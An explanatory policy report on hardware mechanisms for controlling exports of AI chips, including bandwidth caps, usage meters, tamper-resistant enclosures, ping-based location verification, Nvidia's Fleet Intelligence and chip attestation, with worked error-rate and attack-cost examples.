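A cap on fast links is meant to stop a buyer from joining thousands of chips to train a very large model. The October 2022 export rules used a cruder test, the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded by selling the A800 in China, a version of its A100 with link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The cut slowed every link equally and did not limit the number of chips in a cluster. BIS dropped the link-speed test a year after introducing it.

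In the newer "fixed set" proposal, the maker assigns each chip to a group, or pod. Chips communicate at full speed inside the pod and very slowly with anything outside it. Ansari cites a proposed ceiling of 1 gigabyte per second outside the pod, compared with up to 900 for the H100's fast links. Under the alternative, an adjustable cap, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any chip that tries to connect and refuses connections above a set number. Only an authorised party, such as a regulator, can raise that number.

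Both need parts that the H100 lacks. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the H100 can encrypt traffic to the server's main processor but would probably need similar hardware to encrypt its fast links to other chips. With that hardware, whoever hands out the decryption keys could control which chips connect. The designers would also need a secure way to replace broken chips. This is awkward for a fixed set because the replacement was not in the original group.

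A bandwidth limit may be easier to defeat than a licence. To use 2,400 unlicensed chips at full speed, an attacker has to defeat the licence on every one. O'Gara and colleagues warn that to join separate pods, an attacker may only need to compromise a few chips that pass data between them. At $100,000 per chip, the first attack would cost $240 million and the second perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars.

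Changes in training methods also weaken the limit, even without tampering. Ansari notes that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The computers training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. These models were much smaller than frontier models, and it is unclear how far the methods can scale. But a limit designed today would have to work for the whole life of the chip, and nobody has published an analysis of what speed limit would block frontier training while allowing other demanding work.

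The June draft of the Act does not call for such a limit, but a chip maker might still build one in return for easier exports. CNAS proposed that BIS presume approval of export licences for countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates if the chips have secure location verification, and presume denial if they do not. CNAS suggested later extending the scheme to licensing and bandwidth limits.

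### Metering what a chip does

A meter records how much work a chip has done, for example by counting arithmetic operations, clock cycles or data moved to and from memory. Export regulators might use these counts to detect a customer training a very large model. Avellar and Grunewald describe how a cloud company can already estimate a customer's computation from its own records by multiplying together the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time.

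If 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run for 30 days, they perform about 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations at 40 percent of peak and about 1.6 × 10²⁴ at 60 percent. A company that does not know the true percentage has to assume one, so its estimate could be wrong by half. A meter on the chip could supply the real figure, and a signature made with the chip's private key could show which chip produced it.

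The H100 already counts operations and measures memory use, traffic on its links and power. Its designers intended these counters for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a control because software can reach them through the firmware. A trustworthy meter would need protected counters, a protected key and a way to add up results from thousands of chips without counting the same work twice.

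Someone with physical possession of the chip could try to alter the counters. An owner could also disguise the work by mixing in irrelevant calculations or dividing a job among several cloud companies. Ansari reports that software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but only when users were cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested its accuracy when users try to hide their work.

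Metering would add little to checks on compliance with the November 2026 remote-access rule, which counts capacity rather than use. Metering would matter more if BIS limited the total computation a customer could buy.

### Programmable guarantees in a secure enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put many of these functions into one programmable device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an AI chip that shares a sealed enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can record them, check them against rules and sign a statement about the result. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger the erasure of the secret keys and could also trigger the destruction of the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

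The device is attractive for export control because an authorised party could change its rules after sale. It might limit cluster size one year and report total computation the next. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor accept an update only if enough of the agreed parties approve it.

Most of this remains to be built. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a manufacturer began work in December 2026, the new chips would therefore displace the older ones between mid-2030 and late 2034.

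Retrofitting could be faster. For example, Petrie and Aarne think an outside company might be able to replace the network card through which a chip exchanges data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, noting that monitoring all the traffic between chips would mean redesigning hardware that is proprietary or packaged with the AI chip. A replacement network card can also monitor only the traffic that passes through it, so a retrofit may be ready sooner but support weaker claims.

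The enclosure is the hardest part to check. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that reviewers can verify software and a chip's logical design more rigorously than physical defences, for which the science is less established. They suggest extensive tests on about 1 in 1,000 finished devices. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, testing at that rate would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one, and the tests would still have to detect the problem.

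On paper, physical possession of the chip helps an attacker less here than with the other mechanisms, because the design assumes that the owner will attack. The drawback is the risk of false alarms. If 1 enclosure in 10,000 wrongly destroyed its chip each year, an operator with 100,000 chips would lose ten chips a year, worth about $300,000. The operator also could not open the enclosure for ordinary repairs. Funding has been small for a project this difficult. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in FlexHEG research grants in 2024.

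### Why three surveys disagree

Avellar and Grunewald, Ansari, and Baker and colleagues cover overlapping technologies and can seem to contradict one another, partly because they use different scales. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald gave ping-based verification their lowest maturity rating, "novel", because nobody was yet using it for verification. In April, Ansari had put the software version in the second-highest of four categories, "near-term", because it needed engineering but no basic research. Both ratings were reasonable, but Nvidia's November announcement has since made "novel" out of date.

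The same name can also refer to different activities. Avellar and Grunewald call customer identity checks "established", while Ansari calls them "near-term". Avellar and Grunewald are rating exporters' checks on who buys their chips, which exporters already do. Ansari is rating cloud companies' checks on who rents computing power, and a customer rejected by one cloud company can go to another.

The usefulness of on-site inspections depends on their purpose. Avellar and Grunewald rate them highly effective, and Ansari considers them deployable now, but Baker and colleagues list inspections for undeclared AI clusters only as a supplement to stronger methods. An inspector can confirm that 2,000 licensed chips are where they should be, but can't find a secret data centre without knowing where to look.

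The main disagreement is about how far to trust the chip. Avellar and Grunewald rate ping-based verification "high" for effectiveness, meaning that shell companies, brokers and well-resourced groups with links to a state would find it hard to evade. Ansari says a version with strong tamper resistance still needs research. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are robust, and note that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated such features in leading companies' products. These doubts apply directly to the "high" rating, because a ping proves nothing about a chip if someone has copied its private key.

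Part of the explanation is the threat model. In a July 2025 working paper, Baker and colleagues consider a state determined to hide treaty violations, possibly with help from the companies that design, make and run its chips. Export control is easier in one respect, because there is no reason to think Nvidia would build a secret weakness into its chips for smugglers, even though it has a commercial interest in sales. The buyer's physical control of the chips remains a problem in both settings.

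Ansari also distinguishes physical attacks from firmware attacks. A national laboratory could probably open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing so to thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive. A flaw in the firmware could affect all of them at once. The "high" rating therefore seems fair for small brokers, and perhaps even for a state that must attack each chip separately. It looks too generous if a state-backed group finds a flaw it can exploit with software.

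Ansari concludes that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as defeating it costs ordinary evaders more than complying would and a state's tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find later. That standard comes from nuclear treaties, which give inspectors a right to visit, but no US inspector will examine a smuggled chip in a Chinese data centre. This may not matter much for a location check, because a chip that stops responding is itself a warning, but it matters a great deal for a licence or a bandwidth limit, since the owner can break the seal without anyone outside knowing. Petrie and Aarne make the same distinction: evidence of tampering is enough for checking what a chip has done, but a promise about its future use requires hardware that disables the chip before an attacker gets through.

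## Testing a claim about where a chip is

Ping-based location verification suits independent testing because it calculates the greatest distance a chip could be from a known place. A laboratory can install a chip somewhere, run the check and see whether the chip is within that distance. The physics is simple, but difficulties come from the networks that carry the messages and from owners who may want a false result.

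### From a reply time to a distance

A check takes four steps:

1. A landmark server generates a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark server stops the timer when the signature arrives, and uses the chip's public key to confirm which chip made it.
4. The server subtracts the time the chip needed for signing and converts the rest into a distance.

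The number is random, so an owner cannot have the chip sign it in advance and store the answer on a computer beside the landmark server. The check also depends on the private key staying inside the chip, which a reviewer has to test separately.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that the landmark server can do all the timing, so the chip does not need an accurate, tamper-proof clock of its own.

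Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

> maximum distance in km = 100 × (round trip − processing time), with both times in milliseconds

The server cannot observe the processing time, so it has to assume a value. If it subtracts 4 milliseconds for a chip that can sign in 3, its maximum distance will be 100 kilometres too short, and the check could clear a chip that is outside the permitted area. The safe value is the shortest time in which any chip of that model can sign. A chip that takes longer, perhaps because it is busy, will look farther away than it is.

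Radio and laser signals travel through air and space at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second, faster than signals in fibre. If an owner might have such a link, the server should allow 150 kilometres of distance for each millisecond of round-trip time, because no signal can travel faster than light.

### A chip that is supposed to be in Singapore

Suppose an exporter says that a chip is in a data centre in Singapore. A landmark server in the city receives a signed reply after 5 milliseconds, and chips of this model need at least 3 milliseconds to sign. That leaves at most 2 milliseconds for the signal to travel both ways, so the chip is at most 200 kilometres away if the signal travels through fibre. The chip cannot be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a signal would need at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back through fibre, or about 17 over the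 fastest possible link.

This reply rules out everywhere more than 200 kilometres away, but it does not prove that the chip is in Singapore, because parts of Malaysia and Indonesia are also within that distance.

If the reply takes 33 milliseconds, 30 milliseconds remain after subtracting the signing time, so the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away. It could be in Hong Kong, or it could be in the building next to the landmark server, on a connection that is congested or sends its traffic through another country. Distance sets only a minimum delay, and many other things can hold up a message. A slow reply therefore fails to confirm that the chip is still in the area, but it does not show that the chip has left Singapore.

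The time limit depends on what the check has to rule out. The island province of Hainan is closer to Singapore than Hong Kong is, at about 2,000 kilometres, so a check meant to exclude all of mainland China would need a reply within 20 milliseconds after signing, or about 13 if the owner might have a faster link than fibre. A data centre in Singapore should meet either limit easily. The check is much harder in Hanoi, where a landmark server would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds because the Chinese border is only about 140 kilometres away.

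IAPS therefore proposes spacing landmark servers unevenly. A few would probably be enough for each of North America, Africa and Western Europe, which are far from restricted countries. In East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, one server might cover only a single large city and its surroundings. IAPS estimates that checking worldwide that chips are outside restricted countries would take several dozen servers at most.

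### What real networks do to the result

IAPS tried the calculation on published network measurements. Messages from a data centre in Tokyo took an average of 4.665 milliseconds to reach Osaka. This puts the data centre at most 933 kilometres from Osaka, which rules out China. From Shanghai the average was 24.24 milliseconds, for a maximum of 4,848 kilometres, so a chip in Shanghai that was supposed to be in Tokyo would fail the check. The actual distances are about 400 and 1,400 kilometres, less than half of the first maximum and less than a third of the second.

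The gap arises because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 kilometres, although the cities are 7,500 kilometres apart. Some routes are far worse. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is.

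Slow routes are a serious practical problem because they can make chips in the right place fail the test. After some experiments with real reply times, IAPS thought that a strict limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum might reject such chips often, "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases". This estimate was informal, and better placement of the landmark servers should reduce the rate, but a reviewer still has good reason to ask a maker for rejection rates measured at real data centres.

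Repeating the check helps with temporary congestion. Every signed reply sets a valid maximum distance, so the server can send many challenges and keep the fastest reply. If congestion made 30 percent of replies too slow, independently of each other, the chance of ten such replies in a row would be about 6 in a million. Repetition does not help if the data centre's traffic always takes a long detour, and the operator then needs a better connection or a closer landmark server.

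Using several landmark servers narrows down the chip's location, because the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one. According to IAPS, the best recent methods have a median error under 10 kilometres when landmark coverage is excellent. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a more cautious CSET figure of about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. At 100 kilometres per millisecond, 32 kilometres corresponds to about a third of a millisecond, so a small variation in signing time could be as large as this whole margin.

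More precise methods tend to rely on a riskier assumption about network speed. To narrow down the chip's location, the software may convert delays into distances using the typical speed of traffic on a route, which is well below the speed of light in fibre. This produces an estimate that an owner can distort by using a faster connection than is typical. Reviewers should therefore check whether a product reports the maximum distance physically possible or an estimate, since only the maximum remains reliable when an owner is trying to cheat.

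### How an owner might interfere

An owner can easily slow down a chip's replies. This doesn't help if the check has a fixed time limit, because the chip will fail. It could help if the regulator tolerates slow replies, or if the check uses an estimate that shifts when some replies arrive late. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) argues that deliberate slowing would expose the owner, because the range of possible locations would become suspiciously wide. This argument is convincing where nearly all legitimate chips reply quickly, but if half of them are slow anyway, a few more will not stand out.

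Speeding up replies is harder. A private line can be faster than the public internet, which could cause errors in a system that relies on typical speeds, but it can't exceed the physical limit on signal speed.

The two main weaknesses are a copied private key and the landmark server. Someone who takes over a server can make it report false times, so the servers need protection too. IAPS warns against placing them where a hostile government could reach them.

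IAPS concludes that even the best methods of this kind will not reliably locate every chip held by a capable and determined owner. It compares the check to a spam filter, which is useful although it misses the more sophisticated messages. A central registry of who owns each chip and where it should be would make cheating harder, because a smuggler who could shift a chip's apparent location by only a few hundred kilometres would need chips registered near their real destination.

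### Designing an independent test

A laboratory needs to find out how often a location check is wrong in ordinary use, how well it works when there are faults and whether an attacker can fool it. It should keep these results separate. If a maker tests 980 chips that are in the right place and 20 whose location an expert team is trying to disguise, the check might be right about 970 of the first group and catch 10 of the second. The maker could then truthfully advertise 98 percent accuracy, even though the check missed half of the disguised chips.

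| Part of the test | Location of the chips | Conditions | Result to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Known sites inside the permitted area | Several internet providers, busy and quiet hours, idle and fully loaded chips | Share of chips rejected at each site |
| Faults | The same sites | Heavy congestion, a cable failure, a landmark server out of service | Share rejected, and how long recovery takes |
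| Wrong place | Known sites outside the permitted area | No interference | Share of chips accepted |
| Attack | The same outside sites | An independent team controls the server and its network connection | Whether any chip is accepted, and what the attack cost |

Laboratory staff should confirm each chip's position in person, since an error in the reference position would spoil every result from that site. They could not easily place controlled chips in China, but they could test the same physics at a lawful site a similar distance away. Manila, for example, is about 2,400 kilometres from Singapore, roughly as far as Hong Kong is. Its network would differ from Hong Kong's, so the attack team should also have the fastest connection it can afford.

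Before field tests, the laboratory can check the timing by connecting a chip to a landmark server through a known length of fibre, then adding 100 kilometres of spooled fibre in each direction. The round trip should take about 1 millisecond longer. The laboratory should also measure the signing time of many chips, because the calculation depends on the fastest of them.

The operator of the check should not know which chips are being tested. If the laboratory buys chips and registers them through an ordinary customer account, the operator can't give them special treatment. The landmark servers also need testing. Avellar and Grunewald expect chip makers to set up these servers, so the seller would be running half of the measurement. A reviewer should visit at least some servers and confirm where they are and what software they run.

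The number of sites tested matters more than the number of pings, because all the chips in a data centre share its connection and a bad route will probably make them all fail. A laboratory could run 10,000 checks at ten randomly chosen sites and see no failures even if 26 percent of all sites had a bad route. The chance of a sample of ten missing all of those sites would be about 5 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of sites have this problem, the laboratory would need to test 59 randomly chosen sites without a failure. Renting servers in 59 data centres is expensive, but much less so than discovering bad routes after the rule takes effect.

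### What the error rates mean for investigators

Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000,000 exported chips and smugglers have diverted 3 percent of them, or 30,000. Suppose also that a location check detects 90 percent of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 970,000. The check would produce 27,000 true flags and 9,700 false ones, so about three-quarters of its flags would be correct. It would miss 3,000 diverted chips.

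The table shows how the result changes with the share of chips diverted and the false alarm rate, assuming the check still detects 90 percent of diverted chips. All the inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

| Chips diverted | False alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
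| 3% | 10% | 27,000 | 97,000 | 22% |
| 3% | 50% | 27,000 | 485,000 | 5% |

The last row uses a rejection rate close to the one IAPS feared a strict limit would produce. At that rate, the check would flag about half of all legitimate chips, and its flags would be almost useless to investigators. The second row shows that the same product, with the same accuracy, would give worse leads in a country where smuggling is rare.

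A maker also has to say what period a false alarm rate covers. If 1 percent is the rate for each weekly check and the errors are independent, the regulator in the first example would get about 504,000 false flags a year. Errors caused by a permanently bad route would flag the same chips every week. These are easier to deal with, because an investigator can resolve the flags for a whole data centre in one visit. At 2,000 chips per site, the 9,700 false flags would come from only about five sites.

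Although the check relies on a fixed physical limit, a diverted chip can still pass if it has moved only a short distance or if someone has copied its key. The 90 percent figure also assumes that the regulator counts chips that do not respond as failures. Disconnecting a chip from the internet is the simplest way to avoid a location check, so without that rule the check would catch only careless smugglers.

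### The prototype, the cost and the time before power-on

Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype "rudimentary" and give no error rates, test sites or details of any attempt to defeat it. The prototype is evidence that existing hardware can run the check, but it provides little information about how the check would perform across thousands of data centres.

One estimate puts firmware development at under $1 million and the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It attributes these figures to the IAPS paper, but that paper gives a lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up and maintain the whole system for several years. IAPS tentatively puts each server at $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those rates, fifty servers would cost between $375,000 and about $1.1 million to install and run for three years, roughly in line with the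 paper's total.

The size of the network may explain part of the difference. AI Frontiers cites research that found good accuracy worldwide with fewer than 500 landmark servers. With 500 servers, the higher range is $5,000 to $25,000 per server each year. A regulator checking only whether chips are outside China could buy the smaller network, but identifying their city would require something closer to the larger one. Even $12.5 million a year would be only $12.50 per chip for a million chips that cost about $30,000 each. Neither estimate includes the cost of investigating flags, which could easily be larger.

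The check works only on chips that are switched on and connected, so if a smuggler diverts a shipment on its way to the data centre, no check fails. To notice the loss, a regulator would need a list of every exported chip and a deadline for its first reply. The deadline would cause false alarms, since chips waiting for an unfinished data centre would not reply either. Spare chips on a shelf raise the same problem later, and an inspector would have to count them by hand.

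### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a product that does part of this. Newsroom America notes that in December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. The software was optional. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that it is free and open source, and that it shows customers where their chips are, monitors the chips' health and uses cryptography to check their integrity.

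The software assesses location using data from the server and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald add that it measures the delays against servers run by Nvidia and that the feature would reportedly appear first on Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100. This is broadly ping-based verification. Its security depends heavily on whether it uses a physical maximum or an estimate, and Nvidia did not specify which in its announcement of the new requirement.

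Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States will have to use the tool. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data centre chips and lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The company will also keep visiting customers' sites after shipment. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

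The figure of 100,000 chips is less than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Installing the software was mostly voluntary, and customers with something to hide were the least likely to install it. It is unclear whether Nvidia checks the location of all these chips or only monitors the health of some of them.

The new requirement should bring in less willing customers, but it leaves gaps. It does not apply to a company that buys servers for its own use, or to a shell company that claims to. Nvidia also has less influence over customers who buy through resellers. Offering partner status may give it some leverage. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that Southeast Asian cloud providers had to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. The prospect of a faster export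 licence could also persuade customers. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped it get approval.

Anyone can already read the published code to see what the software collects and sends. A researcher with a suitable server could also install the software at a known place, compare the reported location with the real one, and repeat the test on slower or less direct connections. A few dozen volunteers in different countries could produce the first independent figures on how often the software is wrong in ordinary use.

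Outsiders need Nvidia's cooperation to answer other questions, because the customer's software does not show where Nvidia's servers really are, how often chips across the whole fleet fail, or what Nvidia does when one fails. Testing an attack would also require permission, because it would involve deceiving a live compliance system. For now, the evidence that reaches BIS would come from a customer using the seller's tool, and neither the customer nor the seller is independent.

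BIS could make location checks easier to audit with existing technology. For each check, it could require a record of the random number, the signed reply, the times of sending and receipt, the identity of the landmark server and the chip's firmware version. An auditor could then recalculate the distance instead of simply accepting the reported location. The auditor would still have to trust the recorded times, so BIS might also run a few landmark servers itself and compare the results.

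In the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Fleet Intelligence helps detect and prevent smuggling but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He also said he had not believed that Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the centre of reports about missing chips, was diverting them to China. A tested location check would give BIS better evidence than a seller's belief about its customer.

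### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association has called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", while Representative Foster says that Nvidia privately considered them feasible. Foster cosponsors the Chip Security Act and has nothing in writing from Nvidia, so his account alone would be weak evidence.

Public evidence suggests that Nvidia's chips can support location checks. Shortly before the House bill was introduced in May 2025, Foster told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. That same month, AI Frontiers reported that Nvidia had acknowledged it could develop a system to transmit limited data, including a chip's location. James Petrie, a chip security specialist who had worked on firmware at Intel, told the publication that he did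 not think the update would be much work. Nvidia has since built a tool and plans to require some customers to use it.

The association's term "infeasible" is now hard to defend for a basic check on new chips whose owners cooperate. The June draft would also let exporters comply through site audits, which are plainly feasible because BIS already carries out similar visits. The association's term "untested" is still fair, since nobody has published error rates or the results of an independent attack. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that its tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America. A year later Huang said that it helps prevent smuggling, but he gave the committee no supporting figures.

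Foster wants to go further, and plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, which the system would verify before a chip could connect. Fleet Intelligence does not show that this is feasible, because it reports on chips without stopping them. A false alarm would also do far more harm under such a law. In the example of a million chips, a 1 percent error rate would give investigators 9,700 false leads today, but under an operating licence tied to location it would shut 9,700 lawful chips out of the network.

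## Testing a chip's identity and its resistance to tampering

A location check fails if a smuggler has copied the chip's private key, because a laptop in Singapore could then answer every challenge while the chip trains models in China. Reviewers therefore have to trace the chip's identity back to the factory and find out how much it would cost the owner to extract the key.

### From the factory to the verifier

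Two published specifications and an open design cover most of this chain. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, describes how a chip derives its keys from a factory secret and the firmware it loads. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the standards group DMTF, defines the messages a device uses to send its certificates and signed measurements. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into their processors, creates keys according to DICE and can sign SPDM replies. It began at the Open Compute Project, where companies share designs for data-centre hardware. Its specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, is detailed enough for a reader to follow a whole attestation.

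In the factory, the maker burns a random secret into the chip's fuses, a memory that can be written only once. The secret may come from the chip, outside equipment or a mixture of the two, and outside equipment could keep a copy. Whenever the chip powers on, Caliptra's circuits derive the chip's permanent identity key from the secret and then clear the secret from working memory.

The chip then sends its public key to the maker's certificate authority, which signs a certificate, valid until the end of the year 9999, stating that the key belongs to a genuine chip. CHIPS Alliance warns that with the first version of Caliptra alone, an impostor in the supply chain could submit its own key for signing. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of these requests. A draft from the Open Compute Project describes a related weakness in SPDM, where the request is signed only with the key awaiting certification.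 That signature shows that someone holds the private key, but not that the key is inside a chip. An impostor who obtained a certificate this way could pass location checks from any computer, without a real chip.

The next link is the measured start-up. Before each piece of firmware runs, the chip computes its fingerprint and mixes it into a new secret:

> next secret = HMAC(current secret, fingerprint of the next firmware and the chip's security settings)

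HMAC is a one-way function, so nobody can work back from the result to the earlier secret. Each new secret produces a new key pair, and the previous key signs a certificate for it. Changing one byte of the firmware or unlocking the chip's debugging functions therefore gives the chip a different key. Nvidia already sells a network processor that works this way, the BlueField-3. Its certificates contain fingerprints of the firmware, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

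The verifier uses SPDM commands to collect the certificates and signed measurements, and compares the measurements with reference values for approved firmware. Intel describes an Nvidia service that makes this comparison using values Nvidia stores. A wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, shows that anyone can download these values. BIS could therefore run its own verifier without relying on Nvidia's verdict.

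BIS would depend on Nvidia to explain what the values cover. A developer who had worked out the steps of GPU attestation still had to ask on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* For its network devices, Nvidia lists reference values only for measurements that affect the device's security. Such a list could omit a setting that matters to an export rule but not to security.

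The last link is revocation, which withdraws trust from a certificate. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists three possible results for the certificate behind its driver reference values: good, revoked and unknown. A regulator has to decide in advance how to treat "unknown", because accepting it would let a revoked certificate pass whenever the status service was unreachable. Caliptra has no general service for revoking the identities that owners add to their chips. CHIPS Alliance advises owners to keep a list of accepted certificates or to revoke a certificate authority further up the chain, though revoking an authority could also cut off chips that should still be trusted. A list of accepted certificates would suit export control well, because a regulator needs a register of exported chips anyway.

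| Link | Whom the verifier must trust | What an outsider can test |
|---|---|---|
| Key creation | The factory and the source of the random number | Whether chips in a large sample share a key, but not whether someone kept a copy |
| Certificate | The maker's certificate authority and production line | Whether the authority issued more certificates than the factory made chips, if the maker opens its records |
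| Measured start-up | The code fixed in the chip, and the other parts of the chip that send it measurements | Whether different firmware or an unlocked debugging function changes the report |
| Signed report | The chip's protection of its private key | Whether the verifier rejects old or altered reports, and what it costs to extract a key |
| Reference values | The maker's list of approved firmware | Whether the values match firmware that the reviewer has examined |
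| Revocation | Whoever has to discover and report a stolen key | How soon the verifier rejects a test chip after the maker revokes its certificate |

A laboratory can test most of the later links with a few purchased chips, but it needs the maker's records or an inspector on the production line to test the first two.

### When the owner is the adversary

Most data-centre security protects a machine's owner from outsiders, or a cloud customer from other customers and the cloud company's staff. The second kind includes confidential computing, in which hardware shields a customer's code and data from the company running the server by keeping them in a trusted execution environment. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, explains that the customer need not trust the cloud company's software but must trust the company not to attack the hardware physically. In export control, the regulator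 wants to check the company that has the hardware.

This gap results partly from commercial choices. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that designers have favoured trusted execution environments that slow computation very little, even when this makes them less resistant to physical attacks. Cloud companies already have guards and locked buildings, so they have little reason to pay for slower chips.

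The published threat models reflect the same priorities. Caliptra's includes attackers who have the device in hand but excludes attacks that open the chip's package. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that Nvidia's confidential computing covers "basic" physical attacks, such as eavesdropping on the connections to a chip, but not "sophisticated" ones. For export control, a reviewer should ask Nvidia how much money, skill and equipment an attack must require to count as "sophisticated".

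Attestation is especially vulnerable because it depends on a private key and fails once an attacker has read that key. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) contrasts this with secure boot, which checks firmware signatures using a public key that an attacker may read but must not be able to replace. Ansari considers the gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could resist a state with physical access to the chip "substantial but … narrowing".

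Caliptra lets a new owner burn extra random values into a chip, giving it a fresh identity that someone who stole the factory secret cannot derive. This defence protects an honest owner from a thief in the supply chain, but it does not protect a regulator from the owner. An exporter could instead burn in the values before shipping and register the new identity with BIS. A copy of the factory secret would then be useless to a smuggler, who could still try to extract the new secret from the chip.

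### How evaluators grade an attack

The makers of payment cards have long had to plan for attackers who hold the product. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, assumes that attackers can obtain samples and study them for as long as they like. Evaluators use it to convert the effort behind a successful attack into points for five factors:

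- Time, from under an hour to more than four months.
- Expertise, from a layperson to experts in several fields.
- Knowledge of the design, from public information to secrets that only a few employees know.
- Access, measured by the number of samples the attack uses up or needs.
- Equipment. As a rough guide, tools costing up to €10,000 are "standard", those up to €200,000 "specialised" and anything dearer "bespoke".

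Evaluators score each factor twice, once for finding the attack and once for repeating it on another chip with instructions from whoever found it, and then add the two scores. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, a product with a total of 15 or less gets no rating. A total of 16 to 20 shows resistance to attackers with "basic" potential, 21 to 24 "enhanced-basic", 25 to 30 "moderate" and above 30 "high".

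Suppose two attackers want to copy private keys from the same model of AI chip. A reseller has one trained technician, published information, a handful of chips and €5,000 worth of tools. The technician needs three weeks to find an attack and an afternoon to repeat it. A state laboratory has experts in several fields, confidential design documents, 20 chips and machines costing more than €200,000. It needs three months to find its attack and two weeks to repeat it on each further chip. The points used to rate these hypothetical attacks come from ENISA's tables.

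| Factor | Reseller, finding | Reseller, repeating | State laboratory, finding | State laboratory, repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Expertise | 2 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Access | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Subtotal | 6 | 7 | 22 | 16 |

The reseller's attack scores 13 and the laboratory's scores 38. A chip's rating depends on the easiest attack that works, so if the reseller succeeds, the chip gets no rating. If the laboratory's attack is the easiest one that works, the chip gets the highest rating even though the laboratory has extracted its key. A "high" rating therefore means that a successful attack takes substantial resources, not that the chip is safe from a state.

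The time needed to repeat an attack matters most for smuggling, because a location check uses a different key for each chip. At two weeks per chip, the laboratory would need about 92 years to copy the keys of 2,400 chips with one set of machines. Ten technicians using the reseller's attack, at one chip a day each, would finish in eight months.

The total can hide this difference. If the laboratory found a method that a reseller could easily repeat, the score would be 22 points for finding it plus 7 for repeating it, or 29, which is still "moderate". But any reseller with the instructions would face only the 7-point step. If the laboratory instead extracted a secret that all the chips shared, ENISA's rules would give no points for repetition, and the total would fall to 22. A regulator should ask for both subtotals and whether the whole product line shares any secret.

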